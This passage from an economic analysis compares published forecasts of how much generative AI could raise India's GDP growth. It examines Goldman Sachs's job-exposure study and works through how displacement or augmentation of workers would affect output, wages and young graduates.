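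The $550 billion is also in 2035 prices. If dollar prices rise by 2.5% a year, it would buy what about $430 billion buys today. The five sectors exclude finance and IT, where task-based studies find some of the largest gains. Converting the figure into points of GDP growth would require so many guesses that the result would mean very little.

The accounting and consulting firm EY estimated productivity gains in *The AIdea of India* (2025). Its analysts examined more than 10,000 tasks and concluded that generative AI could fully automate 24% of them and greatly shorten another 42%, freeing eight to ten hours a week for corporate workers. The estimated effect on national productivity is far smaller. AI would raise productivity by 2.61% by 2030 in the organised sector of registered firms, where it would affect 38 million employees, and by "an additional 2.82%" in the unorganised sector of small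 informal businesses.

The national figure is so low partly because few workers in India are corporate employees who save a fifth of their week. Wages are also a small part of total costs in manufacturing and construction, so even large time savings don't reduce those costs by much. EY expects the largest gains in services, where labour is a larger share of costs.

EY's wording can be read in two ways. If each percentage applies to its own sector, and the gains build up over five years, productivity would grow about 0.5 percentage points a year faster. If the percentages are two parts of a single 5.4% gain for the whole economy, it would grow about 1 percentage point a year faster. In either case, the effect on GDP would be as large only if people kept working the same number of hours. EY also made the estimate when it considered AI agents to be in their infancy, so it may underestimate what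 the technology can do by 2030.

*From Promise to Power* (2026), a report from IBM and the government's IndiaAI programme, estimates that AI could add more than $500 billion to India's economy by 2030. This estimate is harder to interpret. If it means that GDP in the year 2030 would be $500 billion higher, annual growth would have to be about 1.9 percentage points higher from 2025, twice Bloomberg's upper figure. If it is the sum of gains over several years, the effect on growth is much smaller.

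### Two much lower estimates

The Ayre Think Tank, founded by the businessman Calvin Ayre, published a far smaller estimate for India. IANS's *AI could add $79 billion to India's economy in a decade* (2026) gives the think tank's central estimate as $79.1 billion after ten years, with a range of $39.6 billion to $118.7 billion. The think tank released the estimate in November 2026 as part of an index of how ready young people in the Commonwealth are for AI.

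The same exercise produced figures for other countries. RNA News' *Rwanda to gain US$237 million GDP boost if it capitalises on AI* (2026) explains that researchers applied scenarios from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to each country's economy. The result is an increase in the level of GDP after ten years. India's three figures are almost exactly 1%, 2% and 3% of a $3.96 trillion economy, and the IMF economists' range for Russia, Central Asia and emerging Asia outside China was also 1% to 3%. Ayre's researchers therefore probably multiplied the IMF's regional percentages by India's GDP.

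Spread over ten years, those percentages are worth 0.1 to 0.3 points of growth a year. This figure is converted from the IMF's result, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent forecast. The conversion also treats India like the average of a very mixed group. The dollar amounts are too low because they are percentages of today's economy. After ten years of 6.5% growth, 2% of GDP would be about $150 billion. EconoTimes' *Ayre Index Estimates US$360 Billion Gap in Modeled Economic Gains* (2026) notes that Ayre's report page describes its total for the less prepared countries as illustrative, which seems right for India as well.

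Cognizant, an American IT services company with most of its staff in India, also published an estimate in November. According to *AI adoption could add up to $84 billion annually to India's GDP* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), AI could add $28 billion to $84 billion a year under realistic rates of adoption. That is 0.7 to 2.2% of a $3.9 trillion economy.

Cognizant's realistic estimate is best read as a 0.7 to 2.2% increase in the level of annual GDP. If it meant 0.7 to 2.2 points of extra growth every year, it would be one of the most optimistic forecasts. The range is 3 to 10% of Cognizant's upper limit, which is $830 billion in additional annual GDP if the entire workforce used AI and every productivity gain became output. That limit only makes sense as the amount by which yearly GDP would be higher once everyone had adopted AI. Cognizant gives no date for reaching the realistic range, so converting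 it into annual growth requires assuming one. Over ten years it would add 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, and over five years twice that.

Cognizant surveyed 700 employees and 75 senior executives in India. Of the employees, 97% said AI had made them more productive, by 15% on average. But people are not very good at judging their own productivity, and the executives reported much less benefit. 84% had not seen AI reduce costs, and 91% reported no effect on revenue. Dhruvaraj adds that Cognizant does not regard the $830 billion as a forecast. The survey gives a good reason for that caution, because the time employees save has to affect a company's accounts before it can affect GDP.

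### The forecasts side by side

| Publisher | Period | Estimated gain | Real or nominal | What it counts | Points of GDP growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics (October 2026) | No dates published | 0.4 to 0.9 points a year | Presumably real | GDP growth from higher productivity | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| NITI Aayog (September 2025) | 2024 to 2035 | $500 billion to $600 billion in 2035 | Real | GDP from adoption of AI, including robots | 0.7 to 0.8 |
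| OpenAI, Z47 and Zinnov (May 2026) | To 2035 | 1.0 to 1.5 points a year | Presumably real | GDP growth if all sectors use AI systematically | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| PwC India | By 2035 | Over $550 billion | Nominal | "Economic value" in five sectors | No conversion possible |
| EY (2025) | By 2030 | 2.61% (organised sector) and 2.82% (unorganised) | Not specified | Productivity gains from generative AI | No firm conversion |
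| Cognizant, in Dhruvaraj (November 2026) | No date | $28 billion to $84 billion a year | Not specified | GDP, if workers' productivity gains become output | No conversion without a date |
| Ayre Think Tank, in IANS (November 2026) | Ten years | $79.1 billion (range $39.6 billion to $118.7 billion) | Not specified | Level of GDP in IMF scenarios | 0.1 to 0.3 |

### Why are the numbers so far apart?

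Among the forecasts that can be converted, the highest is about fifteen times the lowest, in large part because the publishers asked different questions. NITI Aayog and the OpenAI group started with the growth India wants and asked how much of the shortfall AI could cover. NITI Aayog calls the 8% path aspirational, and reaching its numbers depends partly on carrying out its recommendations, which range from shared computing facilities to a national skills programme. Both forecasts are plans, and can be useful as such even if they are poor predictions. The IMF economists asked what would happen to a country with roughly its current skills and infrastructure, and estimated a much smaller gain.

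Bloomberg's range falls between the two and is closest to the OECD economists' estimate of 0.4 to 1 percentage points a year. That estimate deserves more weight than most of these forecasts because the economists published their full method, including the doubtful figure for AI adoption in India on which the result depends. Their agreement with Bloomberg is mildly reassuring about the size of the range, but it would be stronger evidence if Bloomberg had disclosed its own assumption about adoption.

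Most of the other publishers would also profit from wider use of AI. OpenAI sells it, and two of its employees are among the ten people who wrote its report with Z47 and Zinnov. McKinsey, PwC and EY advise companies on adopting it, and two McKinsey partners sat on the expert council for NITI Aayog's report. A large estimate helps to persuade governments and executives that they must act soon.

Commercial interest doesn't explain all the differences between the estimates, though. Cognizant earns money by installing AI for clients, yet its realistic range is among the lowest, and it explicitly declined to present the $830 billion as a forecast. Whether a publisher shows its working is a more useful test. NITI Aayog explains its estimate fairly well despite McKinsey's involvement, while OpenAI and its partners explain theirs, 1.0 to 1.5 points, poorly.

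The larger estimates (NITI Aayog's, the OECD economists' and Bloomberg's 0.9) also all assume that people stay in work. Their agreement on a gain of about a percentage point is therefore no evidence of how much India would gain if many of those workers lost their jobs and couldn't find others as good.

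## Which parts of India's economy can AI reach?

Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, mainly helps with work done on a computer. Relatively few Indians do such work, but the industries that employ them produce a large share of the country's output. AI's reach therefore looks much wider when measured by output than by jobs.

### Where Indians work and where output comes from

India had 616 million workers aged 15 and over in 2025, according to the National Statistics Office's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026). Farming employed 43.0% of them, manufacturing 12.1%, construction 12.0%, and trade, hotels and restaurants 12.9%. Another 5.8% worked in transport, storage and communications. "Other services", which includes banks, schools and domestic work, employed 13.1%.

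The distribution of output is very different:

| Sector | Share of workers, 2025 | Share of gross value added, year to September 2025 | Output per worker (national average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and mining | 43.3% | about 19% | 0.44 |
| Manufacturing, utilities and construction | 24.8% | about 25% | 1.02 |
| Services | 31.8% | about 56% | 1.75 |

The output shares are averages of four quarterly figures from the government's Press Information Bureau, PIB (2025), because the services share moved between 52% and 60% over that year, partly due to the harvests. The figures come from a GDP series that the statistics ministry replaced in February 2026, as MoSPI's *Provisional Estimates of Annual Gross Domestic Product for 2025-26* (2026) explains, so the current shares may differ a little.

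On these figures, the average service worker produces four times as much as the average farm worker, but services vary widely. *India at Work*, from ICPP, a policy centre at Ashoka University, finds that the services driving India's growth are not the ones creating jobs at scale. Farrag and Robitaille (2026) argue in *India and the Global Economy*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, that India's internationally competitive service firms need highly skilled people, so they are unlikely to absorb the country's largely unskilled workforce the way factories did in other Asian countries.

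Many of India's new workers have gone into farming instead. ICPP's *India's Jobs in Transition* counts almost 104 million additional jobs between 2018 and 2025, more than 40 million of them in agriculture and about 33 million in services.

Most Indian workers also have no employer who could give them an AI tool. A bank can buy an AI system and train its clerks to use it, but a self-employed tailor has to find the tool, pay for it and work out what to use it for. Only 23.6% of workers earn a regular wage or salary, while 56.2% are self-employed and 20.2% do casual labour. In April to June 2026 the salaried share was 49.3% in towns and cities but 16.1% in the countryside, according to the National Statistics Office's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Quarterly Bulletin* (2026). About 71.7% of the workforce is informal, meaning they work without protections such as a written contract, health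 insurance or a pension fund, according to Gupta and Singh's *Artificial Intelligence and Social Transformation* (2026), which cites the International Labour Organization (ILO) and an Indian industry federation.

India's small businesses employ about a fifth of its workers but produce only about 6% of its output. MoSPI counted 128 million workers in unincorporated non-farm businesses in 2025. Each produced about 157,000 rupees of value added, according to Outlook Money's *Employment in Unincorporated Sector Rises 6.18 Per Cent in 2025*. The figure for the whole economy is about 509,000 rupees per worker, based on the gross value added of 313.6 trillion rupees that Zee Business' *India's GDP Data Out! Q3 FY26 growth slows to 7.8%* gives for 2025-26. If AI made all of these small businesses 10% more productive, GDP would rise by only about 0.6%.

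### How Goldman Sachs scored Indian jobs

The investment bank Goldman Sachs published a study of India's exposure to AI in July 2026, less than three months before Bloomberg's report. Business Today's *AI could boost India's productivity more than it cuts jobs* (2026) gives the study's title as "Gen-AI in India: Jobs Crosswinds, Productivity Tailwinds". The study covers everyone who works outside agriculture.

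Goldman's economists graded work tasks by difficulty and estimated what share AI could perform at different levels of ability. *Gen-AI Impact on India Jobs* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, gives examples from levels three to four, such as examining financial records or monitoring whether an organisation follows regulations. If AI can do tasks of that difficulty, it could perform 13 to 15% of non-farm work, which HRKatha's *Up to 12% of India's non-farm jobs face AI substitution risk* (2026) describes as the baseline. The estimate falls to 9% with weaker AI and rises to 17% with stronger AI. Exposure is highest in education, media, finance and professional services, and is only around 8% in construction.

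The economists then considered how much of each occupation AI could take over, and sorted non-farm employment into three groups:

- 42 to 48% is likely to be in occupations that AI complements, because it can do only a limited part of the work and frees time for the rest;
- 8 to 12% is at risk of substitution, because AI can do a larger part of the work;
- the remainder, a little under half, is mostly physical work that AI hardly affects.

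Finance has jobs in both of the first two groups. An analyst could hand basic modelling to AI and spend more time interpreting the results, while a back-office employee who runs routine compliance checks might have little left to do.

The first two groups are less distinct than the percentages make them appear. A bank whose analysts save time with AI could still decide to employ fewer of them, but Goldman's classification puts these jobs in the complemented group either way. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt* describes how the bank combined its displacement score for the United States with an index that IMF economists developed to measure how far a job still requires human judgement, creativity and interpersonal skills. This method separates the two groups better than the share of automatable tasks alone, but it is unclear whether the Indian study used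 it.

ANI's breakdown by occupation gives about 3% of non-farm employment each for clerical support and professional jobs, 2% for service and sales jobs, and 1% for technicians. These are probably the expected losses, because they add up to 9%, which is inside the 8 to 12% range, though ANI's wording could also mean that they are the sizes of the occupations. The expected gains are 4% in physical occupations, 3% in crafts and trades, and 2% among machine operators, which also add up to 9%. Goldman's economists therefore seem to have assumed that total employment would stay about the same, with people moving from offices into manual work rather than into the higher-value roles on which Bloomberg's estimate depends.

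### Nearly half of which workers?

All of Goldman's percentages exclude farming, but the press often omitted this. IANS's *Nearly half of India's workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool* mentions it in the text but not the headline, and HRKatha applied the 42 to 48% figure to "India's workforce".

About 351 million people, or 57% of India's workers, work outside farming. The group whose jobs AI would complement is therefore 24 to 27% of all workers (147 million to 169 million people), and the group at risk of being replaced is 5 to 7% (28 million to 42 million). If AI could do none of the work on farms, Goldman's baseline of 13 to 15% of non-farm tasks would be about 7 to 9% of all tasks.

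The same confusion affects an interview with Santanu Sengupta, Goldman's chief India economist. Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Unlikely To Cause Widespread Job Losses In India* reports that construction and retail together make up around 40% of the workforce. In the official survey, construction and all of trade, hotels and restaurants account for only 24.9% of all workers but 44% of non-farm workers, so Sengupta almost certainly meant the share of non-farm workers.

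### Goldman's growth estimate

Goldman estimated that widespread AI adoption would add around 0.4 percentage points a year to India's labour productivity growth over the next decade. At that rate, output per worker would be about 4% higher after ten years. The estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 points a year, depending mainly on the complexity of the tasks AI can perform. The Free Press Journal article gives the 0.4 points as a gain "over a 10-year period", which sounds like a ten-year total, but the other accounts clearly give it as an annual figure.

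Goldman's estimate is the closest available comparison for Bloomberg's range, and it points to the lower end. Goldman's central estimate equals Bloomberg's lowest figure, and its most optimistic case is slightly below Bloomberg's highest. The two measures are comparable only if total hours worked don't change. Goldman seems to have assumed this, since the job losses and gains in its estimate match.

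Goldman was more optimistic in 2023, when it put India's potential productivity gain at 0.7 points and the share of work AI could automate at 11 to 12%, according to Business Standard. Its range for most emerging economies was 0.7 to 1.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the United States. Goldman Sachs' *AI May Start to Boost US GDP in 2027* attributes the difference to the larger share of people in emerging economies who work in agriculture and construction. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so Goldman's more recent, lower estimate for India must come from other assumptions.

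The 4% gain is also small relative to the share of tasks Goldman counted. If AI did 14% of non-farm work and people spent all the time saved on equally valuable work, output per non-farm worker would rise by about 16%. Goldman presumably expected that firms wouldn't adopt many of the possible uses, or that people would spend the freed time on less valuable work.

Some of the gain may never appear in GDP. Business Today lists education, healthcare, and media and entertainment as the sectors with the largest expected productivity gains. National accounts generally value government services at what they cost to provide. If a teacher at a state school uses AI to prepare better lessons, the pupils benefit, but measured output stays the same until the better education raises what they produce as adults.

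### Is India unusually exposed?

The research firm Equirus Economics calls India one of the most AI-exposed large emerging markets because finance, IT and professional services produce around 23% of its gross value added. Today's AI spreads mostly as software, such as coding assistants and tools that automate office workflows, so it favours economies built on services. Equirus expects AI to spread much more slowly in factories, where firms must first invest in robots and other equipment, according to IANS.

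These three industries' share of employment is far smaller than their share of output. The official survey doesn't list them separately. They fall within two categories that together employ 18.9% of workers, but those categories also include drivers, teachers, nurses and domestic workers. According to ANI's report on the Goldman study, financial services make up around 6% of non-farm employment, or about 3.4% of all workers.

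The 23% overstates how much of the economy AI can reach, because people in these industries do plenty of work that AI can't. If 50 to 80% of their tasks are exposed to AI, the rate OECD economists use, the exposed work is worth 12 to 18% of gross value added. The 23% is also close to the size of an official category that includes real estate and the rent that homeowners are assumed to pay themselves. If Equirus used that category, the exposed share is smaller still, because AI can do little to make housing more productive.

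Measures that cover the whole economy suggest that AI's reach is more limited. In the OECD economists' ranking, India came below other large emerging economies such as Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico. Ohnsorge (2026), the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, finds in the presentation *Jobs, AI, and Trade* that a below-average share of the region's workers is exposed to AI. Gupta and Singh cite an IMF estimate that nearly 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed.

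The whole-economy measures are the better guide to how many people AI will affect directly. Equirus is right that a small, highly productive part of the workforce could still raise GDP noticeably, but the benefits may not spread far beyond those workers. Other households may not even benefit through lower prices, because food, commodities and physical services dominate India's consumer price index, and Equirus considers these largely out of AI's reach for now.

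### Why American job descriptions may mislead

Most exposure measures rely on the American task lists in O*NET. ICPP argues that India needs its own equivalent to measure exposure accurately.

The same job title can cover very different work in India and the United States. An American shop manager might spend the morning on stock reports, staff schedules and supplier emails, all of which AI can help with. The owner of a small Indian grocery may keep track of stock from memory, employ only relatives and order by phone between customers. A measure based on the American job would overstate how much AI could help the Indian grocer.

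The error can also go the other way and understate AI's reach. Indian offices may employ people to copy figures from paper forms, maintain registers or type letters, tasks that American firms handed to ordinary software years ago. An American description of office work would leave these tasks out, even though AI can read a scanned form quite well. The two errors might cancel out nationally, but the separate estimates for shops and offices would still be wrong.

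In *GenAI and the Future of Work in India*, Mehta, Awasthi and Mehta (2026) deal with part of the problem by applying the ILO's exposure index to India's labour force survey for 2023-24. They sort workers into manual, augmentable and automatable occupations. This method accounts for India's mix of occupations, which matters a great deal because so many Indians are farmers and builders, but it doesn't show whether an Indian bookkeeper does the same tasks as a bookkeeper elsewhere.

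Applying one country's job scores to another has produced some alarming numbers. Gupta and Singh repeat an estimate that up to 69% of Indian jobs are at risk of automation, crediting the World Bank and the consultancy McKinsey. The World Bank published that figure in 2016, using American estimates of which occupations computers could take over. It is about ten times Goldman's estimate of the share of all workers at risk of substitution.

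Gupta and Singh's own table is no more reliable. It gives an automation risk of 65 to 75% for "IT / BPO / Services" (BPO is business process outsourcing, such as call centres) and puts employment there at 188 million. That is their figure for the entire services sector, including cooks and bus drivers. Elsewhere in the paper, they put BPO employment at just over five million.

### Could farms and small businesses gain more than expected?

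Goldman left farming out of its calculation, and most task-based studies predict that AI will do little there. AI can't harvest rice on its own, but it could help a farmer decide when to sow, identify pests or choose where to sell. Outlook India's *The Transformer* predicts that AI will raise farm productivity through better-chosen inputs, improved supply chains and crops that match changing demand. Gupta and Singh project that AI advice will raise the incomes of farming households by 5 to 10%.

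Neither source supports its forecast with results from farmers who have used such a service. Good evidence would compare farmers who received the advice with similar farmers who didn't, in the same season, because a good monsoon can raise yields more than an app can. Advice also helps only if farmers can act on it, for example if they can afford the fertiliser it recommends.

The possible gain from farming is still large enough to matter. If AI raised farm output by 5% over ten years with the same land and labour, GDP would be a little under 1% higher. That would add almost 0.1 percentage points to growth each year, about a quarter of Bloomberg's lower figure. Goldman's study excludes farming.

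EY's estimate depends even more on farms and small businesses. EY India's press release *Unlocking productivity gains, GenAI to transform 38 million jobs by 2030* (2025) describes the 2.61% from the organised sector as a boost "to the Indian economy" and the 2.82% from the unorganised sector as additional. This wording suggests that the two figures are parts of a single national gain, with more than half coming from the unorganised sector.

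That is hard to believe if the sector means only unincorporated non-farm businesses. They produce about 6% of output, so their productivity would have to rise by more than 40% in five years to lift the whole economy by 2.82%. If the sector also includes all of farming, the required gain falls to about 11%. That is still more than Gupta and Singh's highest projection for farming households, and millions of self-employed people would have to achieve it by 2030.

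## What happens to growth if AI replaces workers?

Orlik's estimate of up to 0.9 percentage points a year assumes that AI mainly augments workers. He also described a scenario in which AI replaces them. Productivity may still rise then, but people lose jobs and the gains go mostly to business owners and early investors.

Business Standard wrote in its introduction to the interview that Orlik expects AI to augment workers, but he left the question open in his printed answer. He added only that Indian policymakers and IT leaders have emphasised using AI to support employment, which is their goal and may not be what happens.

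### What happens when AI replaces ten workers out of 100

Suppose a firm employs 100 professionals. Each earns 930 rupees a day, about the median inflation-adjusted wage that ICPP gives for Indian professionals in 2025, and produces an assumed 1,500 rupees of value added. The owners get the other 570 rupees. The firm contributes 150,000 rupees a day to GDP.

AI then lets 90 people do the work of 100, and the firm dismisses ten. Output per remaining worker rises by 11%, from 1,500 to 1,667 rupees. But the firm makes exactly what it made before, so it still contributes 150,000 rupees. As in the call-centre example, the effect on GDP depends on what the ten people do next:

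| What happens to the ten | Output of all 100 people, rupees a day | Change in output | Pay of all 100 people, rupees a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep their jobs and the firm sells more (augmentation) | 166,700 | +11.1% | 93,000 to 103,300 |
| They find better-paid work | 170,000 | +13.3% | 95,700 |
| They move into informal work | 154,300 | +2.9% | 88,000 |
| They find no work | 150,000 | 0% | 83,700 |

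The better-paid job is assumed to pay 1,200 rupees and produce output worth 2,000. Informal work brings in 430 rupees, about the average daily earnings ICPP reports for Indians who run a non-farm business without hired help. In the augmentation row, pay depends on whether the firm shares the gain with its staff.

Displacement isn't always bad for growth. If the ten displaced workers find better jobs, the economy gains slightly more than if they had stayed.

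If workers replaced by AI move into informal work, the gain is about a quarter as large as when AI augments workers. If all of AI's gains in India came this way, the 0.9 points would shrink to roughly 0.2, below the bottom of Bloomberg's range. Even that may be too high, because a new street vendor takes some customers from existing vendors, so the economy gains less than the new vendor earns.

If the replaced workers find no other work, GDP could even fall. Suppose the firm pays an American company 2,000 rupees a day for the AI. That payment is an import, so the firm's contribution to GDP drops to 148,000 rupees. The owners are still better off, because they save 9,300 rupees in wages.

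The gain also depends on how long displaced workers take to find better jobs. A year out of work first only delays the gain, but most of it is lost if they stay in informal work for good.

### Wages, spending and tax

Not counting the cost of the AI, the owners' income rises by 16% in all three displacement cases. Total pay falls by 5% if the ten people take informal work and by 10% if they find no work. The 90 who remain produce more, but they may struggle to get a raise while ten people with the same skills are looking for a job. Orlik expected incomes to rise alongside productivity only if AI makes people more productive in their jobs.

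Business owners usually save more of any extra income than their employees do. If workers spend 90% of their pay and owners spend half of their profits, moving 9,300 rupees from workers to owners cuts spending by about 3,700 rupees a day. Local shops then sell less and may cut jobs too. Over time, the owners' savings could pay for new investment and raise growth, but only if they invest in India rather than in America's AI boom.

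The effect on tax revenue is mixed. When someone earning 930 rupees a day loses their job, the government mainly loses the sales tax on what they no longer buy, because they earned too little to pay income tax. It loses more when a well-paid software engineer is out of work. Higher company profits bring in more corporation tax, but a foreign AI supplier's profits may bring in very little.

Governments may also have little money to spare for people who lose their jobs. The credit rating agency Moody's warned in November 2026 that spending that is hard to cut could limit how far emerging-market governments can respond to new shocks, according to Daily Pioneer's *AI can bring productivity gains with job risks* (2026). Moody's expects India's public debt to grow, more because of interest payments than new deficits.

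### Displacement and new tasks

Acemoglu, whose estimate for the United States set the pattern for later forecasts, developed the standard theory of automation and jobs with the economist Pascual Restrepo. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. A new technology then changes the demand for labour in three ways:

change in labour demand ≈ productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

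The displacement effect is the work that moves from people to machines. The productivity effect is the work created when lower costs let firms cut prices, so that they sell more or their customers spend what they save on something else. The reinstatement effect is the work created by new tasks that people do better than machines.

In the example, the displacement effect cuts the workers' share of the firm's value added from 62% to about 56%. To employ 100 people again, the firm would have to sell 11% more. If it passed on all its wage savings and had no other costs, its prices would fall by about 6%, so customers would have to buy roughly 1.8% more for each 1% fall in price. Demand for custom software might respond that strongly, but demand for payroll processing probably wouldn't, because a company only needs to run its payroll once a month, whatever the price.

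Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but barely reduce costs, so they have the full displacement effect and almost no productivity effect. This is a particular problem for India because wages are low. Firms have less reason to replace a poorly paid worker, but when they do, they save little and the economy gains little.

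New tasks don't always make up for those lost to automation. In a 2019 study of the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation reduced labour demand by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by about the same amount. Over the next 30 years, automation reduced labour demand by 0.7% a year, and new tasks offset only about half of that.

AI is creating some new work in South Asia. The share of job postings related to AI rose from 2.9% in January 2023 to 6.5% in March 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* But these postings probably overstate the number of new jobs, because many may be for existing jobs that now also require AI skills. Business Today's *India’s white collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026) lists software developers, systems analysts and web developers among the roles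 for which employers want AI skills.

### Why augmentation could dominate in India

AI can take over relatively few jobs in developing countries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, and that AI could complement workers in another 16.2%. In high-income countries, 14.2% of jobs are at risk. An executive director of the World Bank Group put India's share at risk at slightly over 4%, according to Times of Oman's *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption* (2026).

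An earlier World Bank analysis of South Asia reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It classed 22% of jobs as exposed to AI. About 70% of those jobs, including those of teachers, doctors and lawyers, depend heavily on human judgement or personal contact, compared with 48% in developing countries as a whole. Only 7% of South Asian jobs were both highly exposed and easy to replace, which is at the top of the 5 to 7% range that Goldman Sachs's estimate implies for Indian workers.

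India is also short of experts, so AI can do work that nobody was doing before. In a village without a radiologist, for example, AI can screen patients without taking a radiologist's job. IANS's *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026) describes AI systems that screen patients for tuberculosis and answer millions of farmers' questions.

Foreign demand could help exporters keep their staff even as each person produces more. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) finds that South Asian suppliers in sectors more exposed to AI have gained American customers faster since ChatGPT's release. The finding is based on counts of business relationships, though, and a supplier could have more customers who each spend less.

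Low wages give workers some protection as well. A worker on 930 rupees a day costs roughly $3,000 a year. If a firm had to spend $20,000 connecting AI to its systems to replace that worker, the project would take almost seven years to pay for itself. The same project would pay for itself in about five months if it replaced an American on $50,000. But this protection disappears if the firm needs only a subscription costing a few hundred dollars a year.

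### Why replacement could still do a lot of damage

The share of jobs at risk understates the share of income at risk. The 22% of South Asian jobs that are exposed account for 42% of wage earnings, so they pay about two and a half times as much as other jobs on average. If the 7% of jobs that are replaceable paid as well as the exposed group as a whole, they would account for about 13% of earnings. The true figure is probably lower, since call-centre agents and secretaries earn less than doctors and chief executives. Even 4.5% of India's 616 million workers is about 28 million people.

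Firms can also replace workers without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people. Gupta and Singh expect about 200 million young Indians to enter the workforce between 2025 and 2047, or roughly nine million a year. If companies leave junior posts empty, these newcomers are hurt most, and there are no layoffs for the news to report.

Gupta and Singh's best argument is that, without support, some people who lose a job avoid unemployment by taking low-productivity work, which leaves them little time to look for a job that uses their skills. India has no large-scale unemployment insurance, so a dismissed data-entry operator may have to take whatever work is available. The government's e-Shram register lists more than 310 million informal workers, but registering doesn't give them an income.

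There may also be too few suitable jobs to move into. ICPP finds that between 2018 and 2025, India's wage employment outside farming grew fastest in low-skilled work, more modestly in highly skilled work, and barely at all in mid-skilled work. A clerk who can't become an analyst might therefore end up as a cleaner or a construction labourer. Goldman expects job gains to be in manual occupations too, which is closer to the example's move into informal work than to its move into better-paid work.

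AI still looks more likely to assist most Indian workers than to replace them, but the effect on GDP is less certain because the jobs AI can do are among the most productive.

### What the jobs data show so far

Moody's said in November 2026 that India and the Philippines could be the emerging markets most exposed to AI. It said AI could both raise productivity and displace workers in such countries, but found "no current clear illustration of either trend", Daily Pioneer reported.

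That is a reasonable reading of the national data, in which an effect of the size Bloomberg Economics expects could easily go unnoticed. Moody's had raised its forecast for India's growth in the year to March 2027 from 6.5% to 7%, a bigger change than the 0.4 points at the bottom of Bloomberg's range.

ICPP's employment figures show no sign of large losses. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of people working in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations rose by 0.6 percentage points. India added 2.7 million business, finance and sales professionals, and 740,000 keyboard operators, a group that includes typists and data-entry clerks, whom Gupta and Singh rank among the workers at greatest risk. But more than half of this period came before ChatGPT's release, so an occupation that grew until 2022 and then shrank could still show a net gain.

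Job postings, which react faster than employment, look worse. The World Bank (2025) found that in South Asia, listings for the jobs most exposed to AI and most replaceable by it had fallen by around 20% relative to other occupations since ChatGPT's release. Demand for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to machine operators. Postings for lawyers, teachers and architects, whose work is also exposed but harder to replace, followed roughly the same trend as those for less exposed jobs. Ohnsorge adds that the losses were concentrated in entry-level hiring, while experienced workers gained.

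One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing some workers and helping others, but the timing casts a little doubt on that explanation. The World Bank says postings fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around a chatbot. Technology companies worldwide were also cutting back at the time, after a hiring boom during the pandemic. AI probably explains only some of the 20% fall.

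Studies of the United States, where firms adopted AI sooner, also disagree. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews the research. One study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others, while another found no systematic difference between more and less exposed jobs. Postings in exposed occupations began falling in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and have fallen about equally for junior and senior roles.

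*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that employment of young Americans in exposed jobs declined relative to other groups, although the number employed hardly changed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to mid-2026, finds the largest decline for workers under 30 in the most recent periods. If that continues, and if Indian firms follow American ones, India's more reassuring employment figures may already be out of date.

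### Young graduates

India had too few graduate jobs long before AI could do office work. Surabhi (2026), in *Youth in labour market*, reports that 11 million of the country's 63 million graduates aged 20 to 29 were unemployed in 2023, citing Azim Premji University's *State of Working India 2026*. According to Careers360's coverage of the same study, unemployment was nearly 40% among graduates aged 15 to 25 and 20% among those aged 25 to 29. The 11 million are only 17% of the 63 million, which is lower than either rate, presumably because many of the 63 million are still studying or aren't looking for work.

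Newsreel Asia reports that about half of unemployed graduates find some kind of work within a year, but only around 7% find a permanent salaried job. Graduate unemployment has barely changed in four decades, so AI isn't to blame for it.

Orlik called young graduates a source of potential growth, but they can add to growth only if they find work, and India already has too few jobs for them. Between 2004-05 and 2023, the country gained about five million graduates a year, and only around 2.8 million found employment. If AI cut graduate hiring by a tenth, another 280,000 people a year would be looking for work, and they would be competing with anyone who had lost an office job.

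ICPP finds that workers aged 24 to 35 are slightly more exposed to AI than the working-age population as a whole, and that women are more exposed than men, by 15% on one index and 35% on another. Neither index separates jobs where AI would help workers from jobs where it would replace them, so young people and women could gain more than others as well as lose more.

### What moving into higher-value roles requires

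A displaced worker needs the skills for a better job, enough money to live on while learning them, and often the means to move to another city. Employers also have to be hiring, and training creates few vacancies, though it can help with skills.

World Bank economists found that job adverts in South Asia asking for AI skills offered about 30% more pay than other adverts for the same occupation in the same place. Employers may be paying for the other abilities of people who already have AI skills, so a short AI course wouldn't necessarily raise a clerk's pay by 30%.

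More formal education may not be enough either. ICPP finds that the wage premium for completing secondary school was 9 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2018-19, and the premium for a college degree or diploma was 4 points lower. It recommends teaching people to use AI for the specific tasks of their occupation, with courses tied to jobs where employers are hiring. It also recommends more support for mid-level occupations such as technicians, repairers and nursing associates. These jobs would be a natural move for displaced office workers, but might not be a step up, since real wages for technicians and associate professionals have fallen by about 20% since 2018.

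India's record on retraining is weak. Its main skills programme, Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana, has trained millions of people since 2015. In 2025 the Comptroller and Auditor General, the national auditor, found that only about 41% of people certified in its short courses had been placed in jobs. That figure includes some who would have found work without the training. The auditor also found that bank details for most trainees were missing or invalid, which makes the programme's records hard to trust.

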